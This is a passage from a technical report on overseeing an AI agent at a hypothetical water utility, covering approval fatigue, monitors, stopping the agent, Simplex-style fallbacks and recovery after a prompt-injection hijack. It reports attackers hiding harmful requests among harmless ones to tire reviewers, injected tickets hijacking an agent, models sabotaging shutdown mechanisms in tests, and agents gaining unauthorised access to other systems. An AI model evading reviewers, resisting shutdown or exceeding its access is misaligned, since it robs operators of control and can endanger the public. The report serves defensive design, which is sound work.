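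With this reviewer but no monitor, an attacker in full control of the model obtained a severe action in every episode. When the researchers removed fatigue and the effect of repeated requests, the attacker still obtained one in 93% of episodes. A limit of one approval request reduced the rate to 17%, but it was 37% with two requests and 98% with eight.

Human review helped more when added to the strictest of the paper's monitors, which already blocked every severe action. Asking a person to approve only the most severe calls changed nothing, because none of the attacker's severe calls reached the reviewer. When the person instead reviewed less severe actions that followed untrusted text, mean harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale, with 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. Provenance labels are therefore a better trigger for review than severity alone.

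The size of that reduction depends on what is assumed about the reviewer. The remaining attacks mostly put false content into permitted reports and messages, which real reviewers may catch less often.

### How carefully people review

The best field evidence comes from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the rate alone does not show carelessness. But the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these requests. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

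The testers were working on a practice project with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic used the results to promote its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An operator responsible for a town's water would probably take more care. Still, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is far below the 90% in the simulation. At that rate, a single harmful request would get through 86% of the time, so limiting the number of requests would do little.

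Claude Code users were much more critical of plans than of commands, rejecting 39% of the plans presented for approval. This may be because plans leave more room for disagreement, but it also fits the idea that people pay attention when requests are infrequent and clearly matter. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Besides fatigue, reviewers can also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Refusing a request should therefore take no more work than approving it.

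Confidence and expertise are poor protection against missing an agent's errors or deception. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios. The researchers found that effective warnings interrupt the work and are easy to check.

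An attacker can also cause the fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is reliable for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the software escalated 88% of routine actions, an attacker who hid one harmful action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the attack began to succeed. In the same model, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the best setting. These numbers depend on an assumed fatigue curve, but the direction of the effect agrees with what Anthropic measured.

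### The utility's five tools

The utility's agent receives about 100 outside messages a day. If each message started a task, and tasks averaged 0.57 approval requests as in the simulation, there would be about 57 requests a day. That is too many for a night operator who covers three plants, so the engineers require approval in only a few cases. All the figures are invented.

| Tool | Runs without a separate approval | Waits for a person | Refused | Requests expected |
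|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | All readings | None | None | None |
| Open a work order | All orders, with a daily check of a sample | None | Orders above a daily limit | None |
| Send an e-mail | Fixed wording with a date or order number, to a registered supplier | Free text or an attachment | Unregistered recipients | 3 a day |
| Restart a server | The reporting server | Other servers on the approved list | The server that carries the alarms | 1 a day |
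| Change the chlorine target | Results from 0.9 to 1.1 mg/L, under the evening's approved work order | Results outside that range | Anything beyond the monitor's hourly or daily limit | 6 a month |

The agencies' examples of actions that need a person's approval, read strictly, cover the fixed-wording e-mails and resets of the reporting server, because they include all data leaving the network and all system resets. The managers allow both without approval because an error in either would do little harm, and because approving 20 routine e-mails a day would make the operator less attentive to the other requests.

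The chlorine rule closes the gap that the monitor's daily limit left for a patient attacker. The agent can lower chlorine to 0.9 under the standing work order but needs an operator's approval to go below that. If the operator wrongly approves a request, the daily limit still applies.

The monitor allows two approval requests per task and six per shift. Chlorine has a separate limit of two per shift because an attacker could otherwise use up the whole limit with e-mail requests and block a dosing change that the plant needs. If nobody answers a request within 15 minutes, it counts as refused and the target does not change. The operator can still change the target from the control-room panel.

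### Signs that approval is failing

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more work than people can properly review, can set in unnoticed long before a harmful action gets through. The utility therefore tracks both what the agent does and how people review it.

Near-total approval is the easiest warning sign to see. It may mean that reviewers have stopped reading, or that nearly every request is harmless and the monitor should allow that kind without asking. Either way, the process needs changing. Decisions made within seconds are a stronger sign that reviewers have stopped reading, especially if they never open the records behind a request. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision with full evidence took more than half a minute. In Yan's study, the group that had to allow or deny every action took about eight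 seconds per action.

Other signs are approval rates that rise towards the end of a shift and staff who ask for broader standing permissions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, so software should not treat a run of approvals as a reason to widen the agent's permissions.

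The most direct check is to copy the method of the Claude Code experiment. Once a week, the utility's monitor shows the operator a harmful test request and discards it whatever the operator decides. A missed test shows that the screen, the workload or the training needs attention. Even if operators catch all of 20 tests, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three.

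If operators miss several tests, the managers first reduce the number of requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and removing incentives to approve by default. At the utility, one such incentive is that an operator who refuses an e-mail has to write it themselves. Until the results improve, the managers assume that operators will approve every request, and let the agent keep a tool only if they could accept the worst action the monitor would then allow.

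## Stopping the agent and switching to a fallback

If the monitor blocks an action or an operator declines to approve it, the agent keeps running and can try something else. Sometimes the utility has to stop the agent and switch to a fallback, meaning the people, rules or simpler controller that take over. Engineers should design the stop and the fallback together, because staff who cannot run the plant without the agent will hesitate to stop it.

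### What should trigger a stop

Repeated refusals are the easiest trigger to set up. One refusal usually means that the agent made a mistake or the policy is too narrow, but an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions may be following someone else's instructions. Retrying can also get a forbidden action past a check that sometimes errs. If a check wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals and its errors are independent, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of at least one getting through within 10 tries at 40%. The utility's monitor applies fixed rules, so repeating a forbidden call gets the same result. Retrying can still work against a detector, a tired reviewer or a check based on a noisy measurement.

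The agent also needs something useful to do after a refusal. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soteria* that blocking an unsafe action can leave an agent stranded. In their design, the agent writes a plan before it acts, and software verifies the plan against the policy. If a later action is unsafe, the software blocks it and uses the verified plan to guide the agent. The average task success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives, with no policy violations. The utility uses a simpler method, in which the agent may respond to any refusal by opening a work order asking a person to look at the problem.

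Some problems are visible only across several calls. For example, an agent that restarts the same server four times in an hour may have permission for each restart. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Software can sometimes detect this early. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a study in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

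False alarms limit what such a monitor can be allowed to do. Suppose each of the utility's 3,000 outside messages a month starts a task, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks (an invented rate). It would raise about 30 false alarms a month, compared with perhaps three hostile messages, few of which would succeed. The utility therefore responds to an unusual sequence by suspending one permission and asking the operator. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

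A reading near a limit is dangerous whatever caused it, so this trigger doesn't depend on a theory about the agent. The utility's triggers, with invented thresholds, are:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Three refusals in one task | End the task and set aside the message that started it |
| Ten refusals in a shift | Stop the part of the agent that made the calls |
| An unusual sequence of permitted calls | Suspend the permission and ask the operator |
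| A dosing change that matches no allowed call or control-panel entry | Stop the whole agent |
| A chlorine level near a limit | Switch dosing to the fallback |

### Who may order a stop

The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act does not specify who may order the halt or on what evidence. Only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping, and none of the 40 fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to resume. Operators have to write these rules themselves.

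A stop button only helps if someone presses it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The utility therefore makes the shift operator responsible for stopping the agent, and lets anyone else in the control room stop it without asking permission. The supervisor and an engineer must both agree to restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an unsafe restart.

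The order to stop should go to the monitor, not to the agent. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Agents can also resist a real order to stop. In tests of 13 models that Perez cites, some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. These tests were contrived, and the comparable rate was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios. Stopping the software around the model does not require the model's cooperation.

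### The stop, step by step

Suppose the utility's hourly comparison of records finds a dosing change that nobody can account for. The stop then runs in this order:

1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** The monitor cancels the agent's token, along with every token that other agents derived from it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation along the whole chain is needed because stopping an agent may otherwise mean finding and stopping each of its sub-agents. Since this change bypassed the monitor, the engineers also replace the key to the dosing controller.
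2. **Freeze pending actions.** These include calls awaiting approval, unsent e-mails and scheduled restarts. The monitor keeps them for review, since some are legitimate work. A restart already under way has to finish, because a half-restarted server is no use to anyone.
3. **Preserve the records.** Software copies the agent's context, its memory, the original messages, the monitor's log and the controller's history to storage that the agent cannot write to. It must do this before anyone restarts the agent, which could erase the context.
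4. **Bring the operation to its safe state.** This is a condition in which the operation does no harm while no agent is directing it.
5. **Hand over.** The operator receives the current readings, the recent changes, the frozen actions, the reason for the stop and a list of jobs that nobody is now doing.

Revocation comes first because a hijacked agent could otherwise keep acting or tamper with the evidence during the other steps. If the chlorine level is already moving towards a limit, the fourth step starts at the same time as revocation rather than after the copying finishes.

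### Operations that cannot simply halt

Pressing an escalator's stop button is generally safe. In a chemical plant, as Perez points out, an abrupt stop can cause the very release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the process down in sequence. On a railway, halting one train affects others. The utility's agent has some jobs that can wait and others that cannot:

| Job | What happens if the agent just stops | Safe state |
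|---|---|---|
| Answering supplier e-mail | Replies are late | Messages wait for staff |
| Restarting servers | A faulty server stays faulty | Only the engineer on call restarts servers |
| Sorting alarms | An urgent alarm may go unnoticed | Every alarm goes straight to the operator |
| Setting the chlorine target | The last target stays in force, even if an attacker chose it | The target returns to 1.0 mg/L and the dose follows the flow |

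For dosing, an instruction to "freeze everything" can cause harm. If someone freezes the pump's rate while it is dosing at 1.0 mg/L, the dose rises to 2.0 mg/L if the flow halves overnight, or falls to 0.5 mg/L if the flow instead doubles in the morning. Switching the pump off would be worse, because untreated water would enter the pipes. The equipment therefore has to keep adjusting the pump to hold the concentration steady.

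Refusing an action can be dangerous for the same reason. If the river changes and the water needs more chlorine than the monitor's daily limit allows, the refusal leaves the water under-treated until a person intervenes. So the monitor must raise an alarm when it refuses a dosing change while the measured level is drifting. Even the safe target of 1.0 mg/L is safe only for a while, so staff have to check by hand whether it still suits the water.

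### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) presents a general design for such operations, called the Simplex architecture. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one while gaining the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). A capable but untrusted controller normally runs the operation. A verified switch gives control to a simple, verified controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

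Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list but prevent it from adding, changing or deleting items. They then check that the result is in order, which is much quicker than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

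In physical control, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. If so, the system carries out the command, however odd it looks, but it rejects the command if there is any doubt. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight software is complex, and its secondary controller is based on control laws from the older 747, which engineers had long understood. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within conditions the secondary controller can handle.

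Sha lists three properties to verify. The untrusted controller must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switch, the simple controller must run in time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the design allows for. None of these requires the untrusted controller to be reliable, and in one of Sha's examples that controller is a hospital patient who controls a morphine pump. The scheme can therefore handle a hijacked agent as long as the agent cannot reach the switch.

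### When the switch must act

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, state the switching condition precisely. The recoverable states are those from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. The switch must act if the system could leave the recoverable states before the switch next has a chance to act. For a single level *c* with an upper limit *L*, a worst-case rise of *r* per hour and a delay of *t* hours, this means:

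*switch when c ≥ L − r × t*

In the utility's case (with invented figures), the monitor has failed, so its hourly and daily limits no longer apply. The equipment's interlock still caps the target at 2.0 mg/L, but the level in the water can overshoot its target. The level can rise by at most 0.6 mg/L per hour, and detecting the problem and switching takes 20 minutes, or a third of an hour. In that time, the level can rise by 0.2:

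*2.0 − 0.6 × ⅓ = 1.8 mg/L*

The switch must therefore act at 1.8 or lower. If it acts only at 1.9, the water may reach 2.1 before the simple controller takes over.

That calculation assumes a perfect sensor and an immediate response. If the analyser can read 0.05 too low, a true level of 1.8 may appear as 1.75, so the switch has to act at 1.75. If slow equipment lets the level keep rising at the same rate for ten minutes after the switch, the threshold must drop by another 0.1, to 1.65. The same allowances apply at the lower limit. If the level can fall as fast as it can rise, the switch must act at 0.85 to keep the level above 0.5.

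The switch has to be automatic because switching by hand could take too long. If an operator who covers three plants needed 90 minutes to notice the problem and switch, the level could rise by 0.9 in that time. After the other allowances, the threshold would be 0.95, below the normal target of 1.0, so the agent could never be in control.

Switching back to the agent needs a wider margin than switching away from it, or control could keep alternating between the agent and the fallback. Mehmood and colleagues require the margin to cover several time steps instead of one. With three 20-minute steps, the utility's threshold for switching back is 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.15 = 1.25 mg/L. If the engineers suspect a hijack, however, a good chlorine level alone does not justify restoring the agent, because the malicious message may still be in its mailbox.

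The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of what the simple controller can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that this estimate constrains any safe switching logic, and that some easily computed estimates are conservative. The switch acts more often than necessary if the estimate is too cautious, and too late if it is too generous. A proof that assumes working equipment also does not cover faults such as a dosing valve stuck open.

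### Run-time assurance for language-model agents

Run-time assurance methods, including Simplex, check a system while it runs and override unsafe commands. Engineers have developed them for aircraft and spacecraft, and in 2026 several groups applied them to language models.

Wan and colleagues provide the clearest theory. Their system has a gate that decides which actions are acceptable and a fallback that takes over when the proposed action is not among them. Let *αᵢ* be the highest chance that the gate's set of acceptable actions contains an unsafe one at decision *i*, and *η* the chance that the design's safety proof does not hold. Over *T* decisions:

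*chance of a violation ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η*

The hijack rate does not appear in this formula. The result holds even if an attacker controls the model completely or the provider replaces it partway through, provided that no action can bypass the gate. With 480 dosing decisions a year and a one-in-100,000 chance of error at each (invented figures), the gate would contribute a risk of at most about 0.5% a year. Engineers must still justify that error rate, but they can do so by examining simple software and instruments, whereas testing the agent would have taken about 108,000 attacks without a success. If the gate's rules are deterministic, the statistical risk comes entirely from estimating the state of the plant.

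That estimate also has limits. Wan and colleagues prove that no gate can be both reliable and useful when two situations look identical but need opposite decisions. The single analyser that shows 0.3 mg/L is an example. A gate that allows a higher dose in 90% of real losses will also allow it in at least 90% of the cases where the analyser is broken.

Designs for industrial plants follow the same pattern. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), the language model has no authority to execute anything, and an engineered fallback takes over if a validator rejects its proposal. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system that checks each recovery plan against interlocks, operating limits and the physics of the process, and switches to a fallback if no plan is acceptable.

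Other papers are more cautious about how far the Simplex approach carries over. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls its adaptation to language models an open question, because these models fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice in industry, adopts the separation between adviser and gate but states that it does not offer Simplex's formal guarantees.

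How hard it is to switch to a fallback depends largely on the job. Chlorine dosing has a measurable state, known limits and a simple controller that can restore a safe level. An e-mail containing the control-room telephone list has none of these, and no controller can recall it once it has been sent. Such actions have to be checked before they happen, and the monitor remains the main protection.

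### A fallback that does not share the agent's weakness

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two identical navigation units with the same software. A number became too large for the software to handle, and the active unit shut down. The backup had just shut down for the same reason, as Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp recount, and the rocket was lost. *GURU* (2026) reports that faults common to identical copies of software are also the main concern about shared failures in digital nuclear controls, where the established defence is to use different designs.

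A backup language model that reads the same text as the agent can be hijacked by the same message. If each model obeyed 0.2% of hostile messages and their failures were independent, both would obey the same message only four times in a million. But if the backup is a copy of the agent's model, a message that hijacks one will often hijack the other, and the combined rate could be close to 0.2%. Using a different model helps somewhat, although attackers can design text that hijacks several models.

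The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy. This is a reasonable extra check, but it does not make the second agent a suitable fallback. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model trained on numerical measurements to simulate the effects of a language model's proposals before they are carried out. An attacker cannot give this model instructions through a message, but the model is still too complex to verify in the way that Simplex requires.

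The utility has three realistic kinds of fallback. One is fixed rules, which respond immediately and cannot follow instructions in text. Engineers can examine every rule, but the rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) compared an agent that chose its own tool calls with fixed software for retrieving information about a plant's controls. On 40 questions, the fixed software retrieved the same items with a twentieth of the tokens and a third of the typical delay. The questions came from templates, which favours fixed software, but many routine plant tasks are just as predictable.

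The fallback can be a restricted agent with no access to e-mail, tickets or any other text that an outsider could write. It can handle more varied problems than fixed rules, and an outside message cannot hijack it directly. It can still make mistakes, and it may depend on the same provider as the main agent. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. An operator whose main agent and fallback both ran on Fable 5 would have lost both at once.

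Trained staff can handle situations that neither fixed rules nor a restricted agent can, and they can call a supplier to check a claim. However, they are slower, and a false service notice can deceive them too. The utility therefore falls back on fixed rules for dosing, where the fallback has to act within minutes, and on staff for e-mail and servers. If the rules no longer suit the water, the operator takes over dosing.

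The switch and the simple fallback controller need their own power, network connection and credentials, and preferably their own analyser. Running different software isn't enough if they depend on the same equipment as the agent. If they share an analyser, one false reading could cause errors in all three at once.

### Stops that an attacker provokes

An attacker can try to trigger any automatic stop. Someone who cannot make the agent change the chlorine target may still be able to send messages that lead it to propose forbidden actions until the monitor stops it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) proposes halting harmful agents through text in the web pages and tool results they read, and notes that indirect injection uses the same channel. An attacker could also use that channel to halt a useful agent directly.

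The best protection against an attacker who deliberately triggers a stop is a fallback good enough that the stop does little harm. If an attacker triggers the dosing switch, the simple controller holds the chlorine at 1.0 mg/L and customers notice nothing. The same attack is serious if stopping the agent leaves nobody watching the alarms.

Stopping only the affected part of the agent also helps. The utility's mail and dosing parts have separate contexts and credentials, so refusals caused by supplier e-mail can stop the mail part while dosing continues. The monitor counts refusals by source as well as by shift, and sets aside any message that causes three so that the agent doesn't read it after a restart and stop again. An attacker can use many addresses, so the utility keeps the limit per shift and accepts that a determined attacker may delay its correspondence.

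An attacker may also trigger a stop to exploit the fallback. An operator who has suddenly taken over the agent's work at three in the morning may be more willing to believe a caller who claims to be from the pump supplier. The interlock therefore stays active during a stop, and telephone requests need the same verification as usual.

The utility accepts the risk of false stops rather than relax the trigger for dangerous readings. An attacker who can falsify the analyser's readings can trigger the switch, but a switch that ignored high readings would leave the water unprotected when those readings were accurate.

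### What the official guidance requires

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems, because they may be unreliable and can invent information. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

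CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They say operators should set thresholds for switching, such as a minimum level of performance, and that safety and incident procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

The April 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which covers agents more generally, recommends that an agent by default stop and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain. It also recommends graceful degradation, in which a system keeps some of its functions when others fail, and the ability to return to an earlier version that behaved well. For an operation that must keep running, these recommendations only work together, so that a process such as dosing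 continues after the agent stops.

Neither document gives a formula for when to switch, so operators have to calculate their own thresholds. A regulator might also object to the utility's design, because the wording of the December guidance supports treating the choice of how much chlorine goes into drinking water as a safety decision, however small the adjustment. The managers could argue that the agent only proposes small adjustments and leaves the safety decisions to fixed rules and equipment.

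Like the April guidance, the December document advises operators to consider established technology first. The utility must build a conventional dosing controller as its fallback anyway, so managers have to justify the agent by what it adds to that controller, mainly small dose adjustments between 0.9 and 1.1 mg/L as the river changes.

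## Planning for recovery and for work without the agent

The fallback keeps the chlorine at a safe level after the agent stops, but someone still has to repair any damage a hijacked agent did and handle its tickets and e-mail until it is back in service. The utility's managers can prepare by working out how long each job can wait and how much data they can tolerate losing.

### How long each job can wait

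The standard method is business impact analysis. NIST's 2010 *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* divides it into three steps. Planners first list the processes a system supports and estimate the effect of losing each one. They then identify the people, equipment, software and records each process needs to resume. Finally, they decide what to restore first.

The analysis produces three quantities:

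- The maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the longest interruption of a process that its owner will accept.
- The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest that a system supporting the process may stay unavailable before the effects become unacceptable.
- The recovery point objective (RPO) is how far back before the interruption the recovered data may end. With an RPO of one hour, staff may lose the last hour's records.

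The RTO normally has to be shorter than the MTD because work remains after the system comes back. NIST gives the example of a process that has to reprocess data after an outage. In general:

*RTO + time to catch up ≤ MTD*

For dosing, the utility can calculate the MTD from the figures it used for its automatic switch. The agent can set the target as low as 0.9 mg/L without an operator's approval. If control then failed and the level fell by 0.6 mg/L per hour, it would reach the lower limit of 0.5 in 40 minutes. Switching to the simple controller takes 20 minutes, and slow equipment lets the level drift for another ten, so the total of 30 minutes is within the limit. The utility's other figures are also invented:

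| Job | MTD | RTO | Most data loss allowed (RPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dosing | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | None |
| Sorting alarms | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Urgent tickets | 4 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Routine tickets | 5 days | 1 day | 1 hour |
| Supplier e-mail | 3 days | 1 day | None |

These deadlines apply to the jobs rather than the agent, so if staff can handle urgent tickets by hand within an hour, nobody has to rush a suspect agent back into service. NIST also notes that a shorter RTO costs more to achieve, so the utility pays for an automatic standby for dosing but not for e-mail.

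### What a hijack changes

After a hijack, staff may not know at once that something is wrong, and the latest backup may be bad. Both problems are less common after a fire or a disk failure. Because the agent acts under a valid account, investigators cannot find the damage by searching for an intruder's login. The harmful actions are also mixed in with thousands that the utility wanted, all under the same account.

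The damage may go unnoticed for some time. TechTarget reported in August 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems in three incidents, one of which went undetected for months. These incidents did not involve injection, but they show how long an agent's actions can escape notice.

If a hijack is discovered late, the utility can lose far more data than its RPO allows. Suppose it makes a backup every hour and discovers a hijack 21 days after the first bad action. The newest undamaged copy predates that action, so restoring it would lose 21 days of records instead of one hour. If the utility keeps copies for only 14 days, it has no clean copy. It should therefore keep some copies for much longer than it expects a hijack to go unnoticed, and repair individual records where it can.

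An attack can resume when the agent is restored, because the agent's memory may still hold the injected text. The utility's agent has no saved notes, but it writes work orders and later rereads them. An order that quotes a hostile message could hijack the agent a second time.

### The recovery procedure

Suppose an attacker adds a false passage to a contractor's ticket on 2 May, and it hijacks the part of the agent that handles mail and tickets. On 11 May, a technician receives a work order for a pump that does not exist, and the operator stops the agent. The utility then recovers in six steps:

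1. **Find the first bad action.** Staff trace the false order back to the ticket and search the log for the first time the agent read it. They treat everything the agent did afterwards as suspect until someone has checked it. They find 14 false work orders, nine e-mails with wrong delivery dates, and an e-mail containing the control-room telephone list, which an operator had approved. They also check any other agent that used this one's output.
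2. **Reverse or compensate for what followed.** Staff start with the latest action, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. They cancel 11 of the orders, pay for three wasted visits, and phone suppliers to correct the dates. They cannot recall the telephone list, so they change the numbers.
3. **Clear the agent's memory.** They delete its context and remove the injected text from work orders. If the agent kept saved notes, they would have to clear those too. The agent does not do this itself, since it may still be following the attacker's instructions.
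4. **Replace its credentials.** The stop has already cancelled the agent's tokens, so staff issue new ones. They also replace any password or key that the agent could have read. If several agents share a key, a practice that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn makes theft easier, all of them need new ones.
5. **Remove the source text.** Staff take the ticket and every copy of it out of the agent's reach, keeping one for evidence and testing. They also ask the contractor to find out how the attacker got in.
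6. **Test before returning the agent to service.** Engineers give the hostile ticket to an isolated copy of the agent. They check that the monitor blocks the forbidden actions even if the model proposes them, and that the agent can still do its ordinary work. The agent then returns with permission only to read, and regains its other permissions one at a time.

Staff must finish both the third and fifth steps before the agent restarts. If they clear its memory but leave the ticket in place, the agent will read the same text again.

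### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The second recovery step is easier if the utility has already sorted the agent's actions by what staff can do about them:

| Type | What staff can do | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state with no lasting effect | Cancel a work order before a crew sets out |
| Compensable | Make up for an effect that remains | Correct a wrong delivery date and pay the supplier's extra costs |
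| Irreversible | Only limit further harm | Warn customers after under-treated water reaches them |

An action can stop being reversible as time passes. A false work order, for example, is reversible only until the crew leaves. Designers can sometimes extend that time. If the mail server holds the agent's messages for 15 minutes before sending them, staff have that long to notice and cancel a bad e-mail.

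Backups make many deletions reversible, but only if the agent cannot reach them. After the Replit agent deleted a live database, the database's owner restored it. An agent whose credentials also cover the backups could delete the data and every copy within minutes.

NIST recommends storing backups offsite, where the same disaster is unlikely to destroy them. Distance doesn't protect backups from an agent that can log in to both sites. The utility's backup system therefore uses its own account to collect data, and the agent has no permission to use that system. The storage also blocks every account from changing or deleting a copy before a fixed date. Staff regularly restore a sample to check that the backups are readable.

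### Software that undoes an agent's actions

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services without a person's involvement. Separate agents detect faults, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents can change anything, and they never run at the same time.

STRATUS measures the state of the service with a score:

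*severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines*

The weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Before each repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system calculates the severity again. If the severity has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest. In one example, an attempt to install a faulty software version raised the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brought it back to 15.

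Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between repairs never exceeds its level when the system first detected the fault. They call this property transactional no-regression. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that every undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

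The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from the benchmark AIOpsLab. It solved nine, while the best competing agent solved six. STRATUS solved only two when it could not retry, and three when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt. Failed repairs evidently left the service harder to fix. With undo and retry, STRATUS took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223 for the best competitor.

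On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved half of the 18 problems, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. That result is less convincing because in eight of the problems the fault disappeared once STRATUS restarted the affected component. A restart would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

These experiments involved faults, not attacks, and a hijack could get past the severity check. In the original attack on the utility, the chlorine level fell to match the attacker's target of 0.6 mg/L, so no alarm went off. A system that relied on alerts to judge severity would have kept the change. STRATUS also lets severity rise during a repair, as long as it comes down by the end. That is often acceptable for servers, but at a water utility, people may drink water that was under-treated for an hour.

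Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some changes still cannot be perfectly undone, including those that involve outside systems. There is also little evidence from real operations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research, finds that the evidence for rolling back agents' actions and for related practices comes mainly from software repositories and test systems. It found only one study of agent-based applications in live use. The utility can reasonably use automatic undo for server settings, but it still needs a recovery plan that works without automatic undo.

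### When the provider withdraws the model

An operator can also lose an agent without any attack. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, days after releasing them on 9 June. It had received a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the withdrawal the same day and confirmed that its other models remained available.

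Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Customers had no notice and could do nothing to shorten the outage. The quickest response was probably to switch to another model, such as Opus 4.8. But models differ in how easily attackers can hijack them, and an operator who had not tested the replacement would not have known how vulnerable it was. Operators should test a second model in advance, preferably from another provider.

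Fable 5 also came back with a new safety filter, which blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The service sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. An agent that repairs servers could therefore behave differently after the outage, so its operator should repeat the tests before returning it to service.

### Doing the agent's work by hand

Suppose the utility's agent handles 240 tickets a day from staff, contractors and equipment, and a trained employee can handle six an hour (invented figures). Without the agent, the work takes:

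*240 ÷ 6 = 40 person-hours a day*

*40 ÷ 8 = 5 people on eight-hour shifts*

These five people would have no time for other work. If a quarter of the tickets are urgent and staff handle only those, the work falls to ten person-hours a day, which two people can cover. Up to 180 routine tickets a day would wait. After five days, the longest the utility will let them wait, the backlog could reach 900 tickets, or 150 hours of work. An outage of 18 days, about as long as Fable 5's, could leave 3,240 tickets, or 540 hours of work.

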